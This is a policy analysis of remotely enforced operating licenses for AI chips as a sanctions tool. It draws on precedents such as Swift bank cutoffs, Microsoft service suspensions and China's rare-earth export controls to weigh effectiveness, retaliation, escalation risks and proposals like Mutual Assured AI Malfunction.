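A remote lock can work well against thieves. In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, according to CNN. Some traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where their new holders found them remotely locked. CNN's source believed the holders were looking for help to bypass the lock, and said the machines would still have value as spare parts. Like a chip license, the lock worked after the equipment had crossed a border, but it did not get the machines back for the dealer.

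Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, shows how a cutoff can spread beyond the jurisdiction that ordered it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services there four days later. Nayara objected that it had paid for the services and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services by July 30.

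Accounts differ over what happened at the International Criminal Court after the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that he had been disconnected from its services but said it had never suspended services to the court itself. Whoever decided to disconnect him, the court prepared to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package. European officials cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American technology, although the court had apparently never lost service.

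In three of these cases a company had to interpret a government's order, and in Venezuela and India the company first stopped more than it had to. A chipmaker that issued operating licenses might likewise refuse too many, since that would carry less legal risk than granting one to a sanctioned customer. Customers would remember a mistaken refusal even if the chipmaker soon corrected it.

### Permissions that governments can take back

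Export licenses that a government can revoke or must renew offer another comparison. In May 2024 the US Commerce Department revoked some of the licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell phone and laptop chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Hawkins and Wasson (2024) report in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* that Republican lawmakers had pressed for this step after Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

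The revocation did little commercial damage. Huawei shipped only about 2 percent of the world's laptops and desktop computers, and Qualcomm had already said that its sales to Huawei would soon shrink to nothing. The United States had restricted trade with Huawei since 2019, giving the company five years to find other suppliers.

Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory chipmakers, have a US permission similar to a renewable license. Both run large factories in China that need American equipment and parts, and for years they had open-ended US approval to import them. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw this approval at the end of the year, and in December it granted annual approval for 2026 instead. The factories never had to stop, but the companies now need US approval each year. This gives the United States regular leverage over companies from an allied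 country, and gives those companies a reason to build their next factory elsewhere.

### Would a target keep buying the chips?

Petrie suggests that operating licenses might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export restrictions now exclude. The state controlling the licenses could then let a rival become dependent on chips that need them, while keeping the power to stop those chips. The rival would understand this, and China's recent conduct suggests that it would respond before any license was refused.

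On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a weakness to exploit. No public evidence showed that the H20 could be switched off remotely, but the proposals in Washington gave Beijing an argument against the chip.

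Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Fear of a cutoff was probably one motive among several. Officials also wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, and Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 had technically barred H20 installations well before the dispute over backdoors.

The pattern continued with the H200, which is much better suited to training. In January 2026 the United States replaced its presumption of denial for exports of the chip to China with case-by-case review, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It also imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips when they are made abroad and pass through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie. That week Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit the H200 and had told technology companies to buy it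 only when necessary. Later that month Beijing reportedly gave a few large companies conditional approval. Beijing seems to have wanted enough foreign chips to keep its AI developers competitive, but not so many that those developers stopped supporting domestic suppliers.

China's ability to replace foreign chips is uncertain. In mid-2025, Rhodium Group reported that US government sources put Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend AI chips at 200,000 that year, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more by including parts Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. By Rhodium Group's figures, Nvidia shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips in the first part of that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. These estimates and Huawei's plan date from 2025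 and don't measure what Chinese factories have delivered in 2026.

Software also slows the switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which Rhodium Group considers far easier to use than Huawei's alternative. Huawei has reportedly been working on translation software that would let CUDA programs run on its chips.

How long a sanctioning state's leverage would last depends on how quickly the target can replace licensed chips. Suppose a country runs all its AI on licensed foreign chips and then decides to buy only domestic ones. If its total computing power doubles each year, the licensed chips will provide half of it after one year and a quarter after two. If domestic factories can expand the total by only 25 percent a year, licensed chips will still provide 64 percent after two years. In the second case the country stays vulnerable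 for longer, but its switch to domestic chips also slows the growth of its computing power. A sanctioning state that wants to hold back the country's AI might count that as a success.

Refusing licenses would do more harm to countries without a chip industry, because they could not replace the chips with their own. But most of these countries are not rivals that a sanctioning state would want to coerce, and they could buy from another supplier. Rhodium Group describes US efforts to keep Huawei out of AI projects in other countries. Those efforts would be harder if buyers saw the licenses as a tool for sanctions, because Huawei could offer chips that Washington could not shut off.

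## What do cutoffs from financial networks show?

Several times since 2012, governments have had foreign banks cut off from Swift, the network most of the world's banks use to arrange international payments. These cases are the longest record of what happens when a group of states shuts a rival out of a service it depends on. The cutoffs took effect quickly and clearly hurt the excluded banks. But governments imposed other sanctions at about the same time, so it is hard to say what the cutoffs achieved on their own.

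### What can a government cut off?

Swift (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) is a Belgian cooperative owned by banks and other financial institutions. It carries messages about payments but does not hold or move money, as Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) explain in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*. A group of 239 banks founded it in 1973 to replace telex, which often needed more than ten messages for one international payment. By 2020 Swift connected more than 11,000 institutions and carried 37.7 million messages a day.

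Suppose a Turkish importer owes dollars to a Korean supplier. The payment would usually go through these steps:

1. The importer asks its Turkish bank to pay.
2. The Turkish bank sends a Swift message to an American bank where it keeps a dollar account.
3. The American bank deducts the money from that account and sends it through a US payment system to another American bank, where the supplier's Korean bank keeps its dollars.
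4. The Korean bank learns from a further message that the dollars have arrived, and credits the supplier.

Excluding the Turkish bank from Swift blocks the message in step 2, but the bank still has its dollars and can try to send the instruction by another route.

Losing access to dollar clearing is more serious, because it blocks step 3. If the United States forbids American banks to handle the payment, the dollars will not move, no matter how the payment message is sent. The two companies could agree on another currency, but the dollar is hard to avoid in trade. In 2020 it accounted for 86 percent of the value of trade finance on Swift, according to Cipriani and colleagues.

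A reserve freeze applies to money that a country has already saved. Central banks keep reserves of foreign currency to pay for imports and support their own currencies, and they hold much of this money at institutions abroad. A foreign government can order those institutions to stop following the central bank's instructions, so the country still owns the money held there but can't spend it.

Russia faced several of these measures at once. On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Commission and five other governments said they would remove some Russian banks from Swift. They also promised to stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to weaken the sanctions, according to The National (2022).

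### Who ordered the cutoffs, and with how much warning?

The first cutoff began with American pressure on Swift. In January 2012, the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran accused Swift of helping Iran pay for its nuclear program, as Farrell and Newman recount in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). The next month, the US Senate Banking Committee backed a measure that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift.

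In March 2012 the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran, required Swift to disconnect the Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Swift has to follow Belgian and EU law, and on March 15 it announced that it would disconnect them in two days. It called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" (Swift, 2012). In January 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear program, the EU removed many of the banks from its sanctions list and Swift reconnected them.

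In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, which the EU still supported, and gave Swift six months to disconnect certain Iranian banks or face US sanctions. No European law required the cutoff. Swift announced on a Friday in November that it would disconnect the banks that weekend, according to Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability’*. It said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system and did not mention the US sanctions due to return on Monday. In 2014, when campaigners wanted Russian and Israeli banks disconnected, Swift had said it would not act alone "as a result of political pressure," according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel*.

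For Russia, the order again came from the EU. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) prohibited messaging services for seven named banks from March 12. It also covered any company established in Russia that was more than half owned by one of those banks. A second regulation, published on June 3, led Swift to disconnect three more Russian banks on June 14.

| Cutoff | Who forced it | Banks covered | Time from order or announcement to disconnection |
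|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, March 2012 | EU decision, after US pressure | Iranian banks under EU sanctions, including the central bank | 2 days |
| Iran, November 2018 | US threat of sanctions against Swift | Some Iranian banks | 1 or 2 days, after a six-month US deadline |
| Russia, March 2022 | EU regulation | Seven banks and their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries | 10 days |
| Russia, June 2022 | EU regulation | Three more banks and their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries | 11 days |

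The EU limited the harm by choosing which banks to exclude, rather than by exempting particular kinds of payment. In March 2022 it did not exclude the banks that handled energy payments, according to Rappler (2022), so European buyers could keep paying for Russian gas. The weakness of this approach was that customers of an excluded bank could try to send their payments through one that was still connected.

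An excluded bank could still do some business lawfully. The European Commission's *Specialised Financial Messaging Services* (2023) explained that the ban applied to messaging companies, not to the disconnected banks. If a bank was not also under an EU asset freeze, Europeans could confirm permitted payments with it by paper, fax or email. In July 2025, however, the EU prohibited its companies from almost any transaction with the listed banks.

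### What did the cutoffs do by themselves?

The most direct measurement comes from euro payments. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) used account-level records from TARGET2, the system that settled large euro payments between banks. It found that EU sanctions in 2014 and 2022 ended some payments to and from sanctioned Russian banks and reduced the amounts of others. Exclusion from Swift had the largest effect of all the EU measures, according to a summary, *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (Drott and Goldbach, 2023).

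Account records are better evidence than national trade figures, because researchers can compare banks that faced different measures. But they show what happened to a bank, not to the whole country. If a Russian importer moved its account from an excluded bank to one that was not excluded, or started paying in Chinese yuan, the excluded bank's euro payments would fall even if the importer bought as much as before. Drott and Goldbach note that they did not study evasion.

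Asset freezes also make it hard to isolate the effect of losing Swift access. All seven banks that the EU excluded from Swift in March 2022 were already on Western asset-freeze lists, which barred most business with them, according to US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022). A company that stopped paying one of these banks may have had no lawful way to continue, even if the bank had stayed on Swift. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, escaped the first Swift ban, but other sanctions still hurt it, as the title of Global Finance's *Dodging A Swift Ban, Sberbank Still Hit By Sanctions* suggests.

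Researchers have mostly measured the combined effect of the sanctions on Iran. A report by INSM (2026), a German business-funded advocacy group, concludes that Western sanctions greatly reduced Iran's trade, especially after 2012, and almost eliminated its trade in services. It estimates that lifting all EU sanctions would eventually raise Iran's economic output by more than 80 percent, a strikingly high figure that covers far more than Swift. INSM also considers economic mismanagement in Iran very important. *On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare*, which covers Iran and other sanctions cases since 1950, also finds significant effects, but they vary widely.

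Iran's oil revenue is an even worse measure of the effect of the Swift cutoffs. The EU stopped importing Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States restored its own oil sanctions within days of the 2018 cutoff, though it let eight countries keep buying, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SWIFT Suspends Iran Banks*. Revenue would have fallen in both periods even if Iran's banks had stayed connected.

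Farrell and Newman argue that Swift access became a central issue in the nuclear negotiations. This is plausible, since Iran needed a way to receive payment for its exports. They quote Iran's foreign minister as saying that the deal depended on whether Washington wanted to lift sanctions, but he was talking about sanctions in general. The cutoff probably gave Iran more reason to negotiate, but no available study shows how much more.

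This uncertainty would also affect a sanction on AI chips. A government that refused operating licenses would probably restrict new chip exports and cloud services too. If the target's AI industry then slowed down, it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### Why could the United States and Europe do this?

Farrell and Newman call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence." Many global networks grow around a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining the network that others already use. Swift became a hub this way, and as more banks joined, each had less reason to leave.

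A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect," or shut others out of it, which they call the "chokepoint effect."

Besides authority over the hub, a government needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with the internet. Much of the world's online traffic passes through American companies, and the United States used this to gather intelligence. But it had largely committed to keeping online business free of government control, so it had few legal means of making those companies shut other countries out.

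The EU and the United States share power over Swift, since the EU can give it legal orders and the United States can threaten it with sanctions. Farrell and Newman think that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition. In 2018 it succeeded despite European resistance, which suggests that a strong enough threat can substitute for legal authority.

The issuer of chip licenses would be a hub too. If an American chipmaker signed the licenses, the United States would have authority over the hub, but it would still need a law allowing it to order the company to refuse renewals. If the issuer were in a neutral country, the United States might press it as it pressed Swift, by threatening the issuer or its suppliers.

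Foreign customers might object to a license issuer monitoring them, even before it refused anyone a license. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly demanded payment records from Swift, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006. Under European pressure, Swift set up a separate zone that kept most countries' messages out of American data centers, according to Cipriani and colleagues. A chip license issuer would learn from license requests how many chips each owner was running, and perhaps where and for what purpose. A foreign government might consider that a security risk even if it never expected a cutoff.

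### Have cutoffs driven countries to other networks?

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging network, SPFS, in 2014, after European politicians called for Russia's removal from Swift. Few people dispute that the threat of sanctions caused this. But SPFS remains small and mostly Russian. It had 584 participants in 2024, 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Its message traffic fell 11 percent in 2025. The central bank said this was because several large banks had temporarily used another central bank system.

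SPFS has grown slowly partly because Western governments also targeted it with sanctions. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using the network. In November the US Treasury warned other foreign banks that joining could expose them to penalties.

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles yuan payments as well as carrying messages about them, has grown much faster. It processed about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 182.8 trillion (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, which already exceeded the total for 2025, according to 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). The monthly average was about 2.7 times its 2021 level. CIPS had 1,853 participants at the end of August 2026, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), up from 1,280 in January 2022.

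Observers disagree about how much of this growth is due to sanctions. IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, traces the origins of CIPS to just after Iran's exclusion from Swift in 2012. Cipriani and colleagues describe its purpose more broadly, as encouraging use of the yuan in trade and finance.

The recent figures fit the broader explanation better. 凤凰网 quotes a strategist at the Spanish bank BBVA who credits China's promotion of CIPS and its growing trade and investment. It also reports a Goldman Sachs finding that China now settles 30 percent of its goods trade in yuan, up from 13 percent in 2019. Goldman also found that 46 percent of cross-border yuan transactions are bond investments, which are not obviously attempts to escape sanctions.

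Sanctions have still contributed to the growth of CIPS. After 2022 Russia largely replaced the dollar with the yuan in its foreign trade, according to bne IntelliNews' *US hit Russian banks with most effective sanctions yet*. Many banks may also want a backup channel. In September 2026 the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, inferred that more yuan payments were bypassing Swift from the fact that the yuan's share of Swift payments had fallen from its 2024 peak while CIPS kept setting records. That would be a change from 2022, when most CIPS transactions still relied on Swift messages. No published estimate appears to separate the growth that sanctions caused from growth that would have happened anyway.

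A separate network also can't protect a bank from American penalties. In early 2024, after the United States threatened foreign banks that helped Russia, China's Chouzhou Commercial Bank stopped all business with Russia and closed its Russian clients' accounts, bne IntelliNews reported. The bank could have sent messages without Swift, but it was unwilling to risk its access to the rest of the financial system.

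Smaller alternatives have struggled too. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom created INSTEX, a clearing house that let European companies trade with Iran without sending money directly between Europe and Iran. It made its first transaction in March 2020, for medical equipment, and has gone largely unused. Promsvyazbank, one of the seven Russian banks that lost Swift access in March 2022, promotes a payment system called A7. Its chief executive claims about 15,000 business users and up to 2,000 payments a day, according to *【揺らぐグローバル決済システム その陰で、代替システムは独自の市場へと変化】* (2026) by Sputnik 日本, a Russian state outlet. Even if the claim is accurate, 2,000 payments a day is tiny beside the tens of millions of messages Swift carries daily.

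### How well does the comparison fit AI chips?

The table compares exclusion from Swift with a refusal of operating licenses.

| | Exclusion from Swift | Refusal of chip licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 to 11 days after the order in 2012 and 2022 | From about a day to several months, depending on license period and spare licenses |
| Precision | Can single out a bank, but affects all its customers | Can single out a chip, but affects everyone who uses it |
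| Reversibility | Swift can reconnect a bank, but foreign banks must agree to deal with it again | A new license restarts the chip, unless the owner has replaced or damaged it |
| Substitutes | Fax, email, connected banks, SPFS and CIPS | Chips without the mechanism, other makers' chips, rented computing |
| Collateral harm | Trading partners, families sending money home, lawful businesses | Hospitals, banks and other users of the same chips |
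| Control of the hub | Belgian and EU law, plus US threats | Whoever holds the signing keys, and any government that can pressure them |
| What the target already owns | The bank keeps its money unless a separate order freezes it | The owner keeps the chip but can't use it |
| If nobody acts | The bank stays connected | The chip stops |

The financial cases are a good guide to how governments would use a private company to carry out a sanction. Swift said it had no authority to make sanctions decisions, but in 2018 it had to choose between a European policy and an American threat. A chipmaker that signed licenses could face the same kind of choice. The cases also show that governments choose targets with their own needs in mind. The EU spared Russia's energy banks because Europe needed the energy, and a government might keep licensing a rival's data centers if its own companies relied on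 those data centers.

Restoring access may be easier for chips than for banks. A chip can start working again once it receives a new license, but a bank reconnected to a financial network also needs foreign banks to reopen accounts for it. They may refuse because checking its payments for possible crimes is expensive. Partly because of such costs, the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of foreign banks, fell by about 22 percent worldwide between 2011 and 2019.

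But losing a license would be worse for a chip than losing Swift is for a bank. An excluded bank can look for a slower or more expensive channel, while a covered chip stops unless its designers gave it a reduced mode. A refusal to renew is more like a reserve freeze, since the owner keeps the asset but can't use it. Frozen reserves are held in foreign institutions, beyond the central bank's reach, whereas the chips would be inside the target country, where engineers could spend years trying to defeat the licensing mechanism. In a long freeze, the chips would also lose more of their value than reserves do, because newer chips would make them obsolete.

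The slow growth of SPFS is weak evidence that sanctioned countries would be slow to replace licensed chips. A messaging network is useful only if other banks join it, which is why American warnings could hold back SPFS. A chip from another maker can work for its buyer even if no one abroad buys one, although it helps if many programmers write software for it. Farrell and Newman caution that their theory does not apply to goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. AI chips have few suppliers, so a rival's main obstacle is making or buying enough of them.

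If access expired unless renewed, disagreement between governments would make a cutoff more likely. In 2004 human rights groups asked Swift to disconnect banks belonging to Myanmar's military rulers. Swift refused because no EU law required it, and the banks kept their access. If that access had expired every week, Swift would have had to keep renewing it, and a cautious company might have found it safer to let it lapse. In 2018 the United States had to force Swift to cut off banks against European wishes. With expiring access, the EU would have had to persuade Swift to keep renewing despite the US threat.

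Banks had also come to depend on Swift over decades before governments used it against Iran. They joined to make payments cheaper and more reliable, and few were thinking about sanctions. Buyers of licensed chips would know from the start that the issuer could refuse to renew, so a likely target could avoid becoming as dependent.

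## How could a target retaliate, and how could a cutoff escalate?

A state that lost its AI chips could respond with anything from lawsuits to war, and it could begin before the last license expired. No state has faced a mass refusal to renew licenses, so the best evidence comes from how governments responded to other cutoffs. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs and export controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that foreign carmakers and arms makers could not easily get elsewhere. That dispute stayed economic, but a mass refusal could be more dangerous because it would disable equipment the target was already using, perhaps including its armed forces' AI.

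### Lawsuits and counter-sanctions

The mildest response is legal action. Chip owners could sue the issuer for withholding something they had paid for, as Nayara Energy did when Microsoft suspended its services. Their government could also complain to the World Trade Organization, as China did over US chip controls in December 2022. A WTO complaint would probably achieve little, because since 2019 the organization's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, and the United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs.

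Chinese law poses a more immediate threat to a chipmaker that issues licenses. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue, in Chinese courts, anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A chipmaker with business in China might have to either break American law by renewing licenses or pay damages in China for refusing to renew them.

The target country could retaliate against the chipmaker whose licenses were not renewed. China has already acted against American chip companies. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, a memory maker, after a cybersecurity review. In September 2025 its competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. But a country whose Nvidia chips no longer run has little Nvidia business left to threaten, so its government would probably threaten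 something else the sender needs.

### What happened when China withheld rare earths?

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

The United States and China went through two rounds of escalation in seven months:

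| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Announced steep new tariffs | Two days later, began requiring export permits for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| May 2025 | Cut tariffs under a truce, then halted sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine technology | Cut tariffs under the same truce, but approved rare-earth permits slowly |
| June and July 2025 | Lifted the software restrictions | Agreed to approve permits faster |
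| September and October 2025 | Extended export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies | Added five rare earths and claimed control over some foreign products containing Chinese material |
| October and November 2025 | Threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, dropped it, and suspended the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |

China's April permit requirement disrupted manufacturers within weeks. Chinese customs figures for May showed magnet exports down 74 percent from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and the European parts makers' association reported that several of its members' production lines had shut. China had only required a permit for each sale, not announced a ban, and companies could not easily tell a slow approval from a refusal. An issuer of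 operating licenses could create the same doubt by renewing late.

China aimed the October controls partly at AI. It said it would review requests case by case if the buyer wanted rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. A sender that refused operating licenses could therefore put its own chip production at risk. China had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

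The truce has held, but the dispute remains unsettled. China paused its October controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on November 9, 2026, China extended that pause to January 10. China also extended its suspension of the separate curbs on gallium and similar materials to January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It never ended its April 2025 permit system, and rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels in late November, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The same article quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step."

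This record suggests that a powerful target would retaliate within days, restrict something the sender could not quickly replace, and keep part of the restriction after a deal. It also shows that two governments can badly hurt each other's industries and still negotiate. But in 2025 factories ran short of new parts while installed machines kept working. A mass refusal to renew licenses would turn off chips already in service.

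### Seizures, cyberattacks and force

A government could take over foreign-owned data centers on its territory. It could then use the chips until their licenses expired, and its engineers could start trying to defeat the license mechanism. The foreign owner might lose little from the takeover if the issuer was already refusing to renew licenses for every chip in the country.

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows how the effects of a takeover can spread. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Dutch-based company with a Chinese owner. Within days, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

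A target could hack the issuer to steal its signing keys and make its own licenses. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers it linked to China had used a stolen signing key to forge credentials and read email at about 25 organizations, including US government agencies. A government review board found the next year that Microsoft still did not know how they had got the key. A target could also use a cyberattack to shut the issuer down. This would not restore the target's chips, but chips in every country still receiving licenses would begin to stop too. The target could thus use the licensing system against the sender, and short license periods would make the attack more effective. A target that still hoped to have its own licenses restored would have a reason to leave the issuer intact.

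Force is the least likely response, but Japan's response to US sanctions in 1941 is a precedent. In July of that year, the United States froze Japan's assets in response to Japan's advance into southern Indochina. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for less than two years. Its leaders decided to fight while they still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Some historians argue that President Roosevelt had intended to keep releasing money for limited oil purchases, but that officials turned the partial restriction into a complete one by declining to approve the payments. Japan already had plans for expansion, so the embargo was not the only cause of the war.

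Unlike oil, AI chips aren't needed to run tanks and ships. But a target that could no longer use advanced chips might care less about protecting the factories in Taiwan that make them. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a cutoff could weaken one of its reasons for caution in an already dangerous dispute.

### How could a limited cutoff get out of hand?

A target that knows when its licenses will expire has a reason to use its chips quickly. Suppose it has 100,000 Nvidia H100s on 90-day licenses, with renewal dates spread evenly and no spare licenses. On average, each chip has 45 days left. At the training speed assumed earlier, the chips could together perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before they stopped. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared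 Kaplan. With one-day licenses, the chips could perform only about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The target might spend the remaining time on a military model or on finding flaws in the license mechanism. It would also have a reason to launch any planned cyberattack that needed AI before the chips stopped.

Either side could also misread what was happening. Chips would stop in the same way whether the issuer had refused them or its systems had failed. Let R be the probability of a deliberate refusal in a given week, and F the probability of a fault serious enough to stop chips. If only one of them can happen at a time, the probability that stopped chips mean a refusal is:

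R / (R + F)

Suppose F is 1 percent. If chips stop in a calm week, when R is 0.1 percent, there is a 9 percent chance that the cause is a refusal. In a crisis, when R might be 10 percent, the chance is 91 percent, so the target could easily mistake a software fault for a hostile act. An issuer under cyberattack might make the opposite mistake, taking the first signs for an ordinary fault and losing time it needed to protect its keys.

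A target might also fear falling behind permanently. Aarne and Petrie warn that militarily strong states that are falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their military advantage before they lose it. They expect this pressure to be worst if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead could then grow until nobody could close it. Losing most of its chips would make a state fall behind suddenly, and a rival's promise that the cutoff was temporary might not reassure it.

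### Why might the two sides fail to reach a deal?

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that deter from threats that compel. A state uses a deterrent threat to stop an opponent from starting something, so it can announce the penalty and wait. To compel an opponent to act, a state often has to begin the punishment and continue until the opponent gives in. It also needs to set a deadline, or the opponent can delay forever.

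Refusing to renew licenses until an invading army withdraws (compellence) is harder to make work than threatening to stop renewals if the target invades (deterrence), because the target's leaders have to retreat in public. Expiry dates supply the deadline that Schelling thought compellence needs, and they give the target some time to comply before it loses anything. But they also press its leaders to decide by a particular day, when they may not yet know what the sender will accept.

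In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would cost both of them less. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise not to use its strength later.

An invented example shows how a chip cutoff could create this problem. Two states dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both would do better with any settlement that gave the target between 40 and 60. If a year without chips would cut the target's chance of winning to 20 percent, the sender would expect 70 from a war after that year and would concede no more than 30. The target can expect 40 by fighting now, so it has a reason to attack even if the sender offers it 50 today, because the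 sender would have no reason to honor that offer in a year's time.

The argument depends on how much losing AI chips would weaken a country's armed forces, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If the target's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the sender could still credibly promise the target up to 55 percent, and the problem would disappear.

Fearon also argues that states fight because each knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. A target would know how many spare licenses it held and whether its engineers had defeated the mechanism. It would have reason to hide their success, because proving it would let the sender study the method and perhaps block it. The sender might therefore keep up a cutoff that was having much less effect than it believed.

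### Would threats of sabotage keep states from racing?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of being left behind to keep the peace. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

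The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might begin with spying and move on to covert interference with a training run. If that failed, it could attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data center. The three recommend that states try to keep a conflict from spreading by telling each other what would provoke each step, building large data centers away from cities, and allowing some inspection of them.

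Critics have concentrated on whether states could know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival's progress is hard to measure from outside, so a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the line that states are supposed to enforce is too vague and may come too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably enough. Unlike a city destroyed by a nuclear strike, a sabotaged AI project may recover, because the developer may have a copy of the model elsewhere.

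These objections seem strong against MAIM as a way to prevent war, but weaker against it as a prediction of what states will do. States that fear a rival's AI may well sabotage it even if the threat of sabotage deters no one.

Refusing operating licenses would be a gentler way to carry out such a threat, because it kills nobody directly and the issuer can reverse it. A government would still have to decide that a project had become dangerous, so the problem Arnold raises would remain.

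### What if each bloc could switch off the other's chips?

Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing through operating licenses. They compare this to MAIM and consider it less explosive, "both literally and figuratively." The power is meant to let a state that was falling behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology, and they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly.

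If bloc A refused to renew bloc B's licenses, B could still refuse to renew A's, because B would need only a few ordinary computers to sign or withhold them. This gives the arrangement a clear advantage over bombs, since neither side could win by moving first unless it could also break the mechanism on its own chips.

The table shows a hypothetical leading bloc with a million AI chips and a lagging bloc with 300,000. Every chip in each bloc needs a license signed by the other bloc.

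| Situation | Leader's chips running | Laggard's chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign licenses | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Both refuse, and neither can escape | 0 | 0 |
| Both refuse, and the laggard has freed 10 percent of its chips | 0 | 30,000 |
| Both refuse, and the leader has freed 10 percent of its chips | 100,000 | 0 |

In the third case, the laggard goes from having less than a quarter of the total to having the only working chips. If they were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 96 days. A way to escape the shutdown would be of little use to the laggard while both sides were signing licenses, but it would let the laggard gain by provoking a mutual shutdown. A shared power to switch off chips would therefore create an incentive to find a way around it.

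Even if nobody had found a way around the mechanism, each bloc would want to look for one in case its rival succeeded first, and neither could prove that its research was purely defensive. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in any agreement that enforces rules through hardware, and they accept that the possibility of a secret workaround might keep important states from joining.

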